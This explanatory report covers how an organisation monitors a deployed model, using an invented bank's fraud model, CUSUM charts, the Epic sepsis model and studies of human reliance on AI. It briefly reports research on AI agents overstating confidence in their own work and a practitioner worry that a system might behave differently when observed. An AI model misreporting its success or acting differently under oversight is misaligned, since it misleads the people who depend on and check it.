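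AI agents' confidence can also be a poor guide to which outputs are correct. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to judge whether finished programming work was correct. GPT-5.2 Codex gave its own work an average 73 per cent chance of being correct, but only 35 per cent of it succeeded. For Gemini 3 Pro, the average estimate was 77 per cent and the success rate was 22 per cent. Platt scaling reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but given one success and one failure, GPT rated the success higher only 58 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Its corrected estimates would be near 35 per cent for most tasks, and no threshold would separate the good work from the bad. Asking the reviewing model to look for bugs lowered its confidence and seemed to improve the ranking for Claude and Gemini, though with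 100 tasks the improvement was not statistically significant.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense blame training for part of the overconfidence. Most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains. They also found no calibration results in the published reports for any of nine recent model families. The bank would have to produce its own by asking the model for a confidence figure on complaints whose causes the bank already knows. It would have to repeat this whenever the supplier changed the model or its own staff reworded the question, since the wording affects stated confidence.

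## Monitoring the system in operation

Because the model and the payments will both change after testing, the bank has to keep collecting evidence for as long as the model blocks payments. On one philosophical account, though, monitoring the model more means trusting it less.

### Whether monitoring replaces trust

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi treat trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. They build on earlier work with Eleonora Viganò that distinguishes three forms of trust. In simple trust, someone relies on a system without monitoring it and without any belief about whether it is trustworthy. Reflective trust is only the belief that the system is trustworthy. In paradigmatic trust, a person stops monitoring the system because they believe it is trustworthy.

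The examples are three doctors who use a diagnostic system. One stops checking it for good reason, because she has used it many times, learned its error patterns and discussed its design with the engineers. An enthusiastic colleague also stops, but only because the system is easy to use. A third, careful doctor thinks the system is useful but still looks over its outputs for obvious mistakes, which on this account means she trusts it less.

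One objection is that monitoring can increase trust if the checks go well. Ferrario and Loi reply in a footnote that checking past decisions can't raise the trust someone had when relying on them. That is true, but the objection is about later decisions, since the bank wants to know whether to rely on the model tomorrow.

Distinguishing checks made before the bank acts on the model's output from checks made afterwards resolves much of the disagreement. If staff check a payment before the bank acts, the bank relies on their judgement rather than on the model for that payment. If they check a random 500 of the 200,000 payments after the model has decided them, the model still decides every payment, and nobody checks the other 99.75 per cent. The bank is then still placing a great deal of trust in the model by Ferrario and Loi's standard, which allows for degrees of monitoring.

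The random checks also help to meet a condition that Ferrario and Loi take from Jacovi and colleagues, that a system's actual trustworthiness must cause people's trust in it. The first doctor's confidence meets this condition at first. If she then checks nothing for two years, she will stay confident even if the system gets worse. An organisation that relies on a changing system therefore needs some monitoring to keep its reliance warranted.

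Ferrario and Loi similarly conclude that the public can have good reason to trust a doctor who uses AI, partly because she doesn't trust the AI completely. Likewise, the bank's customers have more reason to accept automatic blocks if they know the bank looks for the model's mistakes.

### Two kinds of drift

In December, the bank's customers make more and larger payments, and more of those payments go to foreign shops. This change in the inputs is often called data drift. The model's scores could remain accurate if a foreign payment of a given size is no more likely to be fraudulent than it was in June.

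Concept drift is a change in the link between the inputs and the right answers. Suppose payments of about £900 to a new recipient on a weekday afternoon have nearly always been legitimate, because many are deposits for builders. A gang then starts posing as builders. The payments look the same as before, but one in 20 is now fraudulent instead of one in 2,000. The model still gives them a fraud probability of 0.05 per cent and lets them through.

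Both kinds of drift can occur together, and some changes come from the equipment that records the data. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 article for doctors, lists causes of declining performance in medical models, including new laboratory equipment, new ways of coding diagnoses, and changes in patients and in earlier care. It also reports that models built before the COVID-19 pandemic behaved unpredictably during it.

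The bank can check for data drift on the same day by comparing the amounts, countries and types of phone with those in the test period, and by counting how many payments the model blocked. These checks are quick because they don't require anyone to know which payments were fraudulent, but that also makes them only indirect evidence of errors. They would flag the December payments even if the model handled them well, and would miss the false builders. With 200,000 payments a day, they would also pick up tiny differences. Chance could hardly explain a rise in the share of foreign payments from 10 to 10.3 per cent, but the rise would probably do no harm.

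Checking outcomes shows directly whether the model is making more mistakes, but the results come late. A customer who has paid a fraudster posing as a builder may suspect nothing until the builder fails to turn up three weeks later. The bank can shorten the delay by phoning the customers in its audit sample within a few days, although a customer who still trusts the builder will say the payment was genuine.

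### A good detector and too many alarms

An anomaly detector flags cases that differ from those the system handled when it was known to work. The bank could use one to choose payments for staff to review. Suppose serious failures (frauds that take more than half the money in an account) rise to 20 a day, ten times the bank's target. Suppose also that the detector flags 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of other payments.

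The monitor will catch 16 of the 20 serious failures, but it will also wrongly flag 1 per cent of the other 199,980 payments, or about 2,000. Only about one flag in 126 is therefore a serious failure. Staff have time to review 500 flagged payments a day. If they choose these at random, they will find about four of the 16 failures and have no time left for the payments the model is uncertain about.

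The detector produces so many false alarms because serious failures are rare. To fit every flag into the 500 slots while still catching 16 failures, the bank would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.24 per cent. Even then, 484 of the 500 flags would be false. A detector that strict would probably catch fewer failures too.

The total number of flags is useless as a warning, because it would rise only from about 2,002 a day to 2,016, and chance alone can easily move it by 40 or 50. The number of failures that staff confirm is much more informative. At the target rate, staff reviewing 500 flags a day would find a serious failure about once every two and a half days, and would find four or more on fewer than one day in 1,000. They now find four a day. Staff could therefore discover the problem within a day or two, even though more than 99 per cent of the detector's flags are false, as long as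 they record what they find and the new failures are of a kind the detector can flag.

### Errors that look ordinary

A customer who pays a false builder makes the payment herself, from her usual phone, for an amount that builders often charge, so the detector has nothing unusual to flag. The model also gives the payment a low probability of fraud, so it isn't queued with the uncertain cases. If all 20 daily failures were like this, the detector might catch none of them, even though it had caught 80 per cent of past failures. It would also keep flagging honest customers who spend unusual amounts on their honeymoons.

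Fraudsters make this worse by trying different payments until some get through and then repeating what worked. A second detector trained on the same past payments would probably miss the same frauds.

Random checks can find these errors because every payment has the same chance of selection, however ordinary it looks. They also give the only fair estimate of how often the model is wrong, since flagged payments are untypical by design. The bank therefore shouldn't give up its 500 random checks to clear a backlog of flags, even on a busy day.

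But the random audit is too small to find rare failures quickly. At 20 serious failures a day, one payment in 10,000 is a serious failure, so 500 checks a day will find one only every 20 days on average. By then, 400 customers will have lost most of their money. Finding one failure also wouldn't show that the rate is above target, because even at the target rate there is about a one in ten chance of finding at least one in 20 days. After a long run of checks with no serious failures, the bank can use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the failure rate, but this doesn't help it detect a rise any sooner.

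Complaints may reach the bank sooner. If half the victims reported their losses within a few days, the bank would soon receive about ten reports a day, enough to show that the model was missing its target. But victims of the false builders would report much later.

### Adding up small signs

The audit can detect changes in more common errors much faster. Suppose the auditors also record errors that don't affect whether the model blocks a payment, such as treating rent as a purchase. They normally find 5 a day among the 500 random payments, and the average then doubles to 10. One day with 10 errors is weak evidence of a change, since even at the old average the auditors would find 10 or more about once a month, but several such days in a row are stronger evidence.

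A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up this evidence. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, trace it to a 1954 paper by E. S. Page on industrial quality control. Each day, the bank multiplies the number of errors by 0.693, subtracts 5 and adds the result to a running total. If the total would fall below zero, the bank sets it to zero. In symbols, with *x* for the day's errors and *S* for the total,

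*S* today = the larger of 0 and (*S* yesterday + 0.693*x* − 5)

The alarm goes off when *S* exceeds 6.9. The table gives an invented week in which the average doubles on day 4.

| Day | Errors in the audit | 0.693*x* − 5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −2.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 12 | +3.3 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 8 | +0.5 | 5.1 |
| 7 | 11 | +2.6 | 7.7 (alarm) |

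The figures come from comparing two explanations of the day's count, that errors still average 5 a day or that the average has doubled to 10. If errors occur independently, a count of *x* is 2^*x* × *e*^−5 times as likely under the second explanation as under the first. The natural logarithm of this ratio is 0.693*x* − 5. Adding the daily logarithms is the same as multiplying the ratios, so a total of 6.9, the logarithm of about 1,000, means that the recent counts are about 1,000 times as likely if errors have doubled. Keeping the total from falling below zero prevents a period of few errors from hiding a later increase.

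At the old average, the total tends to fall by about 1.5 a day, so it stays near zero. At the new average, it rises by about 1.9 a day and reaches the alarm threshold of 6.9 in about four days. False alarms on a chart built this way are on average at least *e*^6.9 (roughly 1,000) days apart.

The bank could instead raise an alarm on any day with 14 or more errors. This would produce a false alarm about every 1,400 days but take about a week to detect the doubling. The difference is greater for smaller changes. If errors rose only to 7.5 a day, the single-day rule would take six to seven weeks on average, and the CUSUM two to three. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) found a similar contrast in records of escalator faults. Its chart would have signalled by the 16th observation, even with a limit that allowed only one false alarm in about 3,000 observations.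 A chart that reacts only to single large deviations never signalled, even with a limit that allowed one false alarm in 50.

Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms but delays detection. *KAISEN* (2026), a paper on auditing medical risk models, introduced an artificial change into each of 48 monitoring runs. With the lowest limit, the chart detected 41 of the changes, usually in the period they began, and gave 59 false alarms. With the highest limit, it detected 38, typically two periods late, and gave 11 false alarms.

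The bank also has to choose a baseline for judging new results. Franck and colleagues note that quality engineers usually compare new results with a fixed target or with an initial period of good performance, whereas much of the research on concept drift uses the average of all observations so far. A running average would be risky for the bank because a slow decline would become part of the baseline.

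Even a well-designed chart only detects changes in what it counts. A chart of ordinary errors could miss the false builders emptying accounts, and it could show errors doubling because of a fault in how the model labels rent, even if no fraud resulted. The bank could chart wrong decisions instead, but these are rarer. At 240 a day across all payments, the audit would contain an average of 0.6, and a chart built in the same way, with the same limit, would take about four weeks to detect a doubling. Ordinary errors are useful to chart because they are frequent, but the bank should check from time to time whether they rise and fall with the errors it cares about.

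Franck and colleagues monitor calibration with a CUSUM chart, which compares each stated probability with what happened and doesn't require access to the model's workings. It extends a chart that Steiner and colleagues designed in 2000 for surgical outcomes, which allowed for how ill each patient was so that surgeons who took on the hardest cases wouldn't look incompetent. Similarly, a month with more risky payments at the bank wouldn't cause an alarm if the model had given those payments suitably high probabilities. The chart would eventually signal if 5 per cent of the payments scored at 0.05 per cent turned out to be fraudulent.

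### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, the American software company Epic released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The stays dated from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

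Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the hospital stays. According to a later review, *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, Epic's sepsis prediction model detected 33 per cent of the cases, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Its area under the curve was 0.63, compared with a range of 0.76 to 0.83 on Epic's fact sheet, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*.

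The gap arose partly because Epic and the researchers counted different things. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. The researchers also excluded scores from after a doctor had intervened. This mattered because the model used antibiotics as an input, so it could raise a patient's score once a doctor had begun treating the infection, when even a correct alert might not help.

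We can't tell from these results whether the model had drifted or had never worked well in Michigan. Either way, a hospital could have discovered the problem by comparing the scores with its own patients' outcomes. Results elsewhere varied widely, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

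Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version was better at every site, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the new version by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

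The new version still produces many false alarms. When the researchers set the alert level at each site to detect 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of the patients flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 per cent for the old version. If every score above the alert level counts as a separate alert, and an alert is correct only when sepsis develops within the next 12 hours, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each correct one. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours considerably reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were false.

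The score needed to detect 60 per cent of sepsis cases was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, a group of hospitals in Atlanta. A hospital that copied another's alert level could miss many patients or overwhelm its staff with alerts. The 60 per cent also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30 per cent of sepsis cases in Michigan. If they count as missed, the model detected about 42 per cent of all cases there.

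Epic now gives similar advice. In a 2026 report by the journalist Anuja Vaidya, an Epic spokesperson responded to a separate analysis of sepsis models, saying that most of the studies in it tested first-generation models and that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise models locally. It is unclear how many hospitals do so. *From Algorithm to Bedside* claims that most medical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9 per cent of the healthcare AI models approved by the American regulator had plans for monitoring after release. Hospitals may still have monitored models that lacked such plans, but each would have had to organise the work itself.

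### When acting on a prediction hides the answer

When people act on a system's outputs, their actions can distort measurements of its accuracy. The 2026 sepsis study had this problem because the researchers identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who would otherwise have had neither, and the patient could then count as a sepsis case that the model had predicted. This would make the model look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in recorded sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which makes a large distortion less likely.

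Acting on a model's predictions can also make it appear less accurate than it is. The preprint *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) considers models that warn of harm doctors can prevent. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would become seriously ill without the warning. If doctors act on the warnings and prevent 20 of those illnesses, only 20 of the flagged patients will become seriously ill. In the records, the warnings will appear to have been correct 20 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 40 per cent. The model appears less accurate as doctors prevent more illness, so a hospital might abandon a model that is helping patients.

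In principle, the hospital can correct for this. In the example, the model flagged 10 per cent of patients, and its warnings reduced illness by 20 cases per 1,000 patients, or 2 percentage points. Dividing 0.02 by 0.10 gives 0.20, or 20 percentage points, and adding this to the observed 20 per cent gives the true 40 per cent. Ansari and colleagues derive general formulas of this kind, which closely recovered the true figures in their simulations.

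The hospital can't easily tell how many cases the warnings prevented. It has to estimate the treatment's effect by comparing patients who received it with those who didn't, and the two groups may differ in ways that nobody recorded. The method also assumes that the model makes one prediction per patient and influences doctors only through its alerts, so it wouldn't suit a sepsis score that the hospital recalculates every 15 minutes.

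A simpler method is to withhold the model's output for some patients, chosen at random, and see what happens to them. This gives an unbiased answer, but it becomes hard to justify once doctors regard the model as part of normal care. Simulations by Feng and colleagues, which Ansari and colleagues also discuss, suggest that a CUSUM for calibration becomes less effective as doctors trust the model more. If so, greater trust makes errors both harder to detect and more likely to affect patients.

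The bank has this problem with its 360 daily blocks, because once it stops a payment it can't see whether fraud would have followed. To get an unbiased answer, it could release one block in 100 at random. That would be between three and four payments a day, of which one or two would be fraudulent if 44 per cent of blocks are correct. The bank could limit the test to small sums and refund any losses, but it would then learn nothing about large payments such as house deposits. For most blocks, it can just ask the customer, which works well for stolen cards but badly for scams, where the victim may insist that the payment is genuine. The bank should therefore record error rates for stolen cards and scams separately, and treat the scam rate as less certain.

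The 199,640 payments that go through don't have this problem, because the model didn't change their outcome. Ansari and colleagues show the same for patients without an alert, as long as the model affects treatment only through alerts. The share of these patients who stay well then accurately measures how often the model is right when it gives no alert.

### What practitioners find difficult

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller et al., 2026). The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025 with more than 200 participants from government, companies and universities. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, which produced six categories of monitoring. The examples in the table apply these categories to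 the invented bank.

| Category | What it covers | What the bank might watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Errors in the audit sample |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent | Delays and failed data feeds |
| Human factors | Whether people find it clear and of high quality | Whether staff misread the scores |
| Security | Attacks and misuse | Small payments that test what the model blocks |
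| Compliance | Laws, standards and guidelines | Whether its records meet legal requirements |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people's lives | Whether wrong blocks fall mainly on recent migrants |

Most of this section concerns the first category. The workshop participants paid relatively more attention to human factors, while the published papers had more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored.

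Participants had much the same difficulties as the bank in monitoring functionality. They didn't know how to detect when a model had become stale, or how far performance should fall before someone had to act. They also lacked reliable sets of cases with known answers. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and colleagues, who write that after release the right answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Participants also said that there were no trusted standards for choosing methods or tools, and that it was often unclear what to measure.

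Other obstacles were organisational. Suppliers release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them, and records of what a system did may be spread over several computers. Participants also described a lack of incentives to pay for monitoring or to report incidents. Some also worried that a system might behave differently when someone was watching, which is one reason for the bank to choose its audit sample only after the model has decided.

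The report describes what practitioners found hard in 2025 but does not measure how common each problem is. The organisers invited people with relevant experience to the two smaller workshops, recorded none of the sessions and took the quotations from notes. The report focuses on generative AI, such as language models, although Rao and colleagues consider its concepts relevant to other kinds of learned system.

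### After an alarm

One participant said it was "unclear" what the plan was "for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked who could act on one. Without a plan, the bank might spend the time it gained from early detection deciding who should deal with the anomaly.

Suppose the audit finds 10 ordinary errors a day instead of 5 and the CUSUM gives an alarm. The bank should first check the audit, because a new, stricter auditor could have doubled the count. It can have the auditor regrade some old cases without seeing the earlier grades. If her grades match, the bank can run stored payments from the test period through the model again. Different scores would suggest that the supplier had changed the model or the software around it, and the bank could ask the supplier to restore the previous version. If the model includes a random step, the bank has to compare several runs, since some differences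 between runs are normal.

If the scores are the same, the bank has to find out how the payments have changed. Suppose 10 per cent of payments used to be foreign, and the error rate was 2.8 per cent for foreign payments and 0.8 per cent for domestic ones. The old average was therefore 1 per cent, or 5 errors in 500 payments. If foreign payments now make up 30 per cent, the same two rates give 1.4 per cent, or 7 errors in 500. The change in the mix accounts for two of the five extra errors. The other three must come from changes within the foreign or domestic payments. Either the payments themselves are different, or the same kinds of payment now have different right answers.

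If the main cause is a rise in foreign payments, the bank can send some of them to staff for review or ask the supplier to train the model on more of them. If the link between payments and fraud has changed, the bank needs recent cases already confirmed as fraudulent or legitimate, which take time to collect. Until it has them, a written rule, such as holding first payments to newly opened accounts, may help more than retraining.

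When the alarm concerns serious failures, the bank can't wait for a diagnosis. At 20 failures a day, another 140 customers would lose most of their money during a week's investigation. The person on duty needs permission to impose a temporary rule at once, such as a 24-hour delay on large transfers to new recipients, and to find the cause afterwards. Management also has to decide beforehand which results would limit or end the model's authority, because the people investigating an alarm will often be the ones who recommended the model.

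## Calibrating users' reliance on the system

The bank's model decides nearly all payments alone, but each day staff decide the 500 it is least certain about, and they can see its scores. The model alone would get 100 of these wrong. An analyst who always accepted the score would correct none of those errors, while ignoring it every time would mean getting no help from the model on the 400 it gets right. The bank wants calibrated reliance, which means that analysts rely on the system more when it is more reliable and less when it is less reliable. Most experiments on the subject define reliance as adopting the system's answer.

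### Measuring reliance

Suppose an analyst judges 100 of these payments as fraudulent or honest, and the model is right about 80 of them. She follows 76 of its 80 right answers and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. Because there are only two possible answers, she is right whenever she rejects a wrong one, so she gets 76 + 6 = 82 payments right. After her manager warns her about the model's mistakes, she follows only 8 of the wrong answers, but also only 66 of the right ones. She now gets 66 + 12 = 78 payments right, two fewer than if she had followed the model every time.

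The warning prevented six errors of over-reliance and caused ten of under-reliance. A manager who counted only over-reliance would think the warning had worked. It could still have been worth giving if following wrong advice costs the bank more than about 1.7 times as much as rejecting right advice, so the bank should also record what each error cost.

These counts don't show whether the model changed the analyst's mind. To find out, researchers usually record her answer before and after she sees the advice, as did 20 of 22 studies in the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026). Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for this design, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. Relative AI reliance measures how often the user switched to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the system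 was right. Relative self-reliance measures how often she kept her answer when she was right at first and the system was wrong.

Suppose the analyst was right about 72 payments before she saw any scores: 60 of the 80 that the model got right, and 12 of the 20 that it got wrong.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 76 of 80 | 66 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
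| Relative AI reliance | 16 of 20 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 6 of 12 (50%) | 12 of 12 (100%) |
| Correct decisions | 82 | 78 |

Before the warning, she followed the model's wrong answer on 14 payments. On only six of these had she first given the right answer and then changed it to match the model's. On the other eight, she had already made the same mistake herself. The two measures leave out these eight payments, and greater scepticism did not help with them.

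Asking staff how much they rely on the model is a poor substitute for this test. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on a system followed its advice more often, but their answers explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in what they did.

### Aversion and appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play a university admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. One group first made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results, a second saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten further students.

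The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants'. They had a correlation of 0.53 with the true results, against 0.16 for the participants' forecasts, and choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average instead of $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it. Their confidence in it was about 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.0 among those who had seen no forecasts. Seeing their own, larger errors did not significantly reduce participants' confidence in themselves.

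Across five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. Among those who had seen the model do better, this difference was not statistically significant in one study, but it was significant in a repeat with over 1,000 participants.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, told them that the estimate was 163 pounds, and let them revise their guess. Half read that the figure came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Logg and colleagues measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

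weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised 163 and settles on 153 has given the advice a weight of 50 per cent. On average, participants gave a weight of 45 per cent to advice from the algorithm and 30 per cent to advice from other people. The gap was similar when participants forecast the popularity of songs (37 and 21 per cent) or whether two strangers would like each other (38 and 26 per cent). When 119 researchers predicted the result of the last experiment, they expected on average that people would prefer human advice.

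The two sets of results are compatible. Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had not either, chose the model more often than the human. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people had to choose between it and their own judgement instead of somebody else's. It was also weaker among experienced forecasters, who gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did and were less accurate as a result.

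The bank's analysts are experienced, compare the model with their own judgement and see its mistakes every day. But the payments they review are unrepresentative. The model would be wrong about one in five of those, but it is wrong about only one in 830 of all payments. An analyst who judged it by her own queue could easily conclude that the bank shouldn't let it decide anything alone. Giving people some control can reduce this aversion. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

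### Automation bias among professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's answer despite evidence against it. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

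Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately introduced errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted the suggestions.

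Harm was much rarer in two studies of pathologists, who examine tissue samples. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), specialists abandoned a correct judgement to follow wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments (7 per cent). Time pressure did not make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), readers became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 32 of 5,264 observations (0.6 per cent).

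These percentages depend heavily on how often the system is wrong. The lung model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 observations, so readers seldom had a wrong answer to adopt. Of those 120 observations, 12, or one in ten, met the study's strict definition of harm from following the model. The 7 per cent in the other study is also a share of all assessments, including those in which the advice was right. To measure how well its staff resist errors, an organisation has to divide the number of errors they followed by the number they saw.

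Aversion and automation bias may affect the same person at different times. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' study chose a forecaster for a whole set of cases after seeing its mistakes. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study judged one image at a time, after seeing the system succeed ten times in a row. A bank analyst could argue in a meeting that the model is useless, then later accept its score on a payment she has no time to investigate.

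Doctors using a more recent system relied on it too little in some cases and too much in others. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing one from CORA, a language-model system that cites medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. When they had been wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer in 64.3 per cent of cases. When they had been right and CORA was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6 per cent of cases. They could therefore tell CORA's right answers from its wrong ones to some extent, but made the wrong choice in over a third of cases of each kind.

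### When a person and a system do better together

The doctors improved with CORA, but they might have done better by always giving its answer. By the study's counts, CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5 per cent, about five percentage points more than the doctors with its help.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). These figures are Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results.

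The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which performed better alone. When people did, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when AI did, the combination performed worse than AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and people with AI 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people reached 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

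Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. The same authors' update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the much smaller set of comparisons that included AI alone, they did worse by 0.35 than the better of people alone and AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the authors checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. But the result agrees with the earlier analysis, which people carried out on almost entirely different studies.

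Medical trials give similar results. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether access to a language model helped doctors with written cases. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, among 50 doctors the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, but the doctors with AI were not clearly better than AI alone.

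There are exceptions. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with a language model's help scored about 10 per cent higher than the better of the two working alone.

A bank shouldn't assume that having a person make the final decision makes its model safer. It could have analysts judge the same past payments with and without the model's score, and compare both results with the model's own. If the model does better alone on stolen cards and analysts do better on scams, because they can phone the customer, the bank could give each the cases they handle best. Vaccaro and colleagues found that only three of the 106 experiments in their original analysis divided the work this way. In the 2026 analysis, experiments that did so had better results, but they may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

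### What explanations and confidence displays change

In the 2024 meta-analysis, neither explanations nor displayed confidence significantly affected how well people and AI performed together, though an explanation might help users see when a system is wrong. In *AutoAnalysis*, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but here too the experiments may have differed in other ways.

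Explanations seem to make people follow advice more, whether or not it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0 per cent of cases without an explanation and 37.7 per cent with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to follow right advice when explanations included examples than when they listed the features behind an answer. But people were also less likely to resist wrong advice when given explanations with examples than when given no explanation. Even a faithful explanation can make people more likely to accept a wrong answer if it makes that answer look well supported.

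Citations had a similar effect in the CORA study. When CORA was right and the doctor had been wrong, doctors switched in 76.9 per cent of cases if they thought a citation supported its answer, and in 34 per cent if they thought none did. When CORA was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they did. These samples are small, and the doctors rated the citations themselves, so some may have seen support because CORA had already persuaded them. The citations were still useful on average, because CORA was right more often when they supported its answer.

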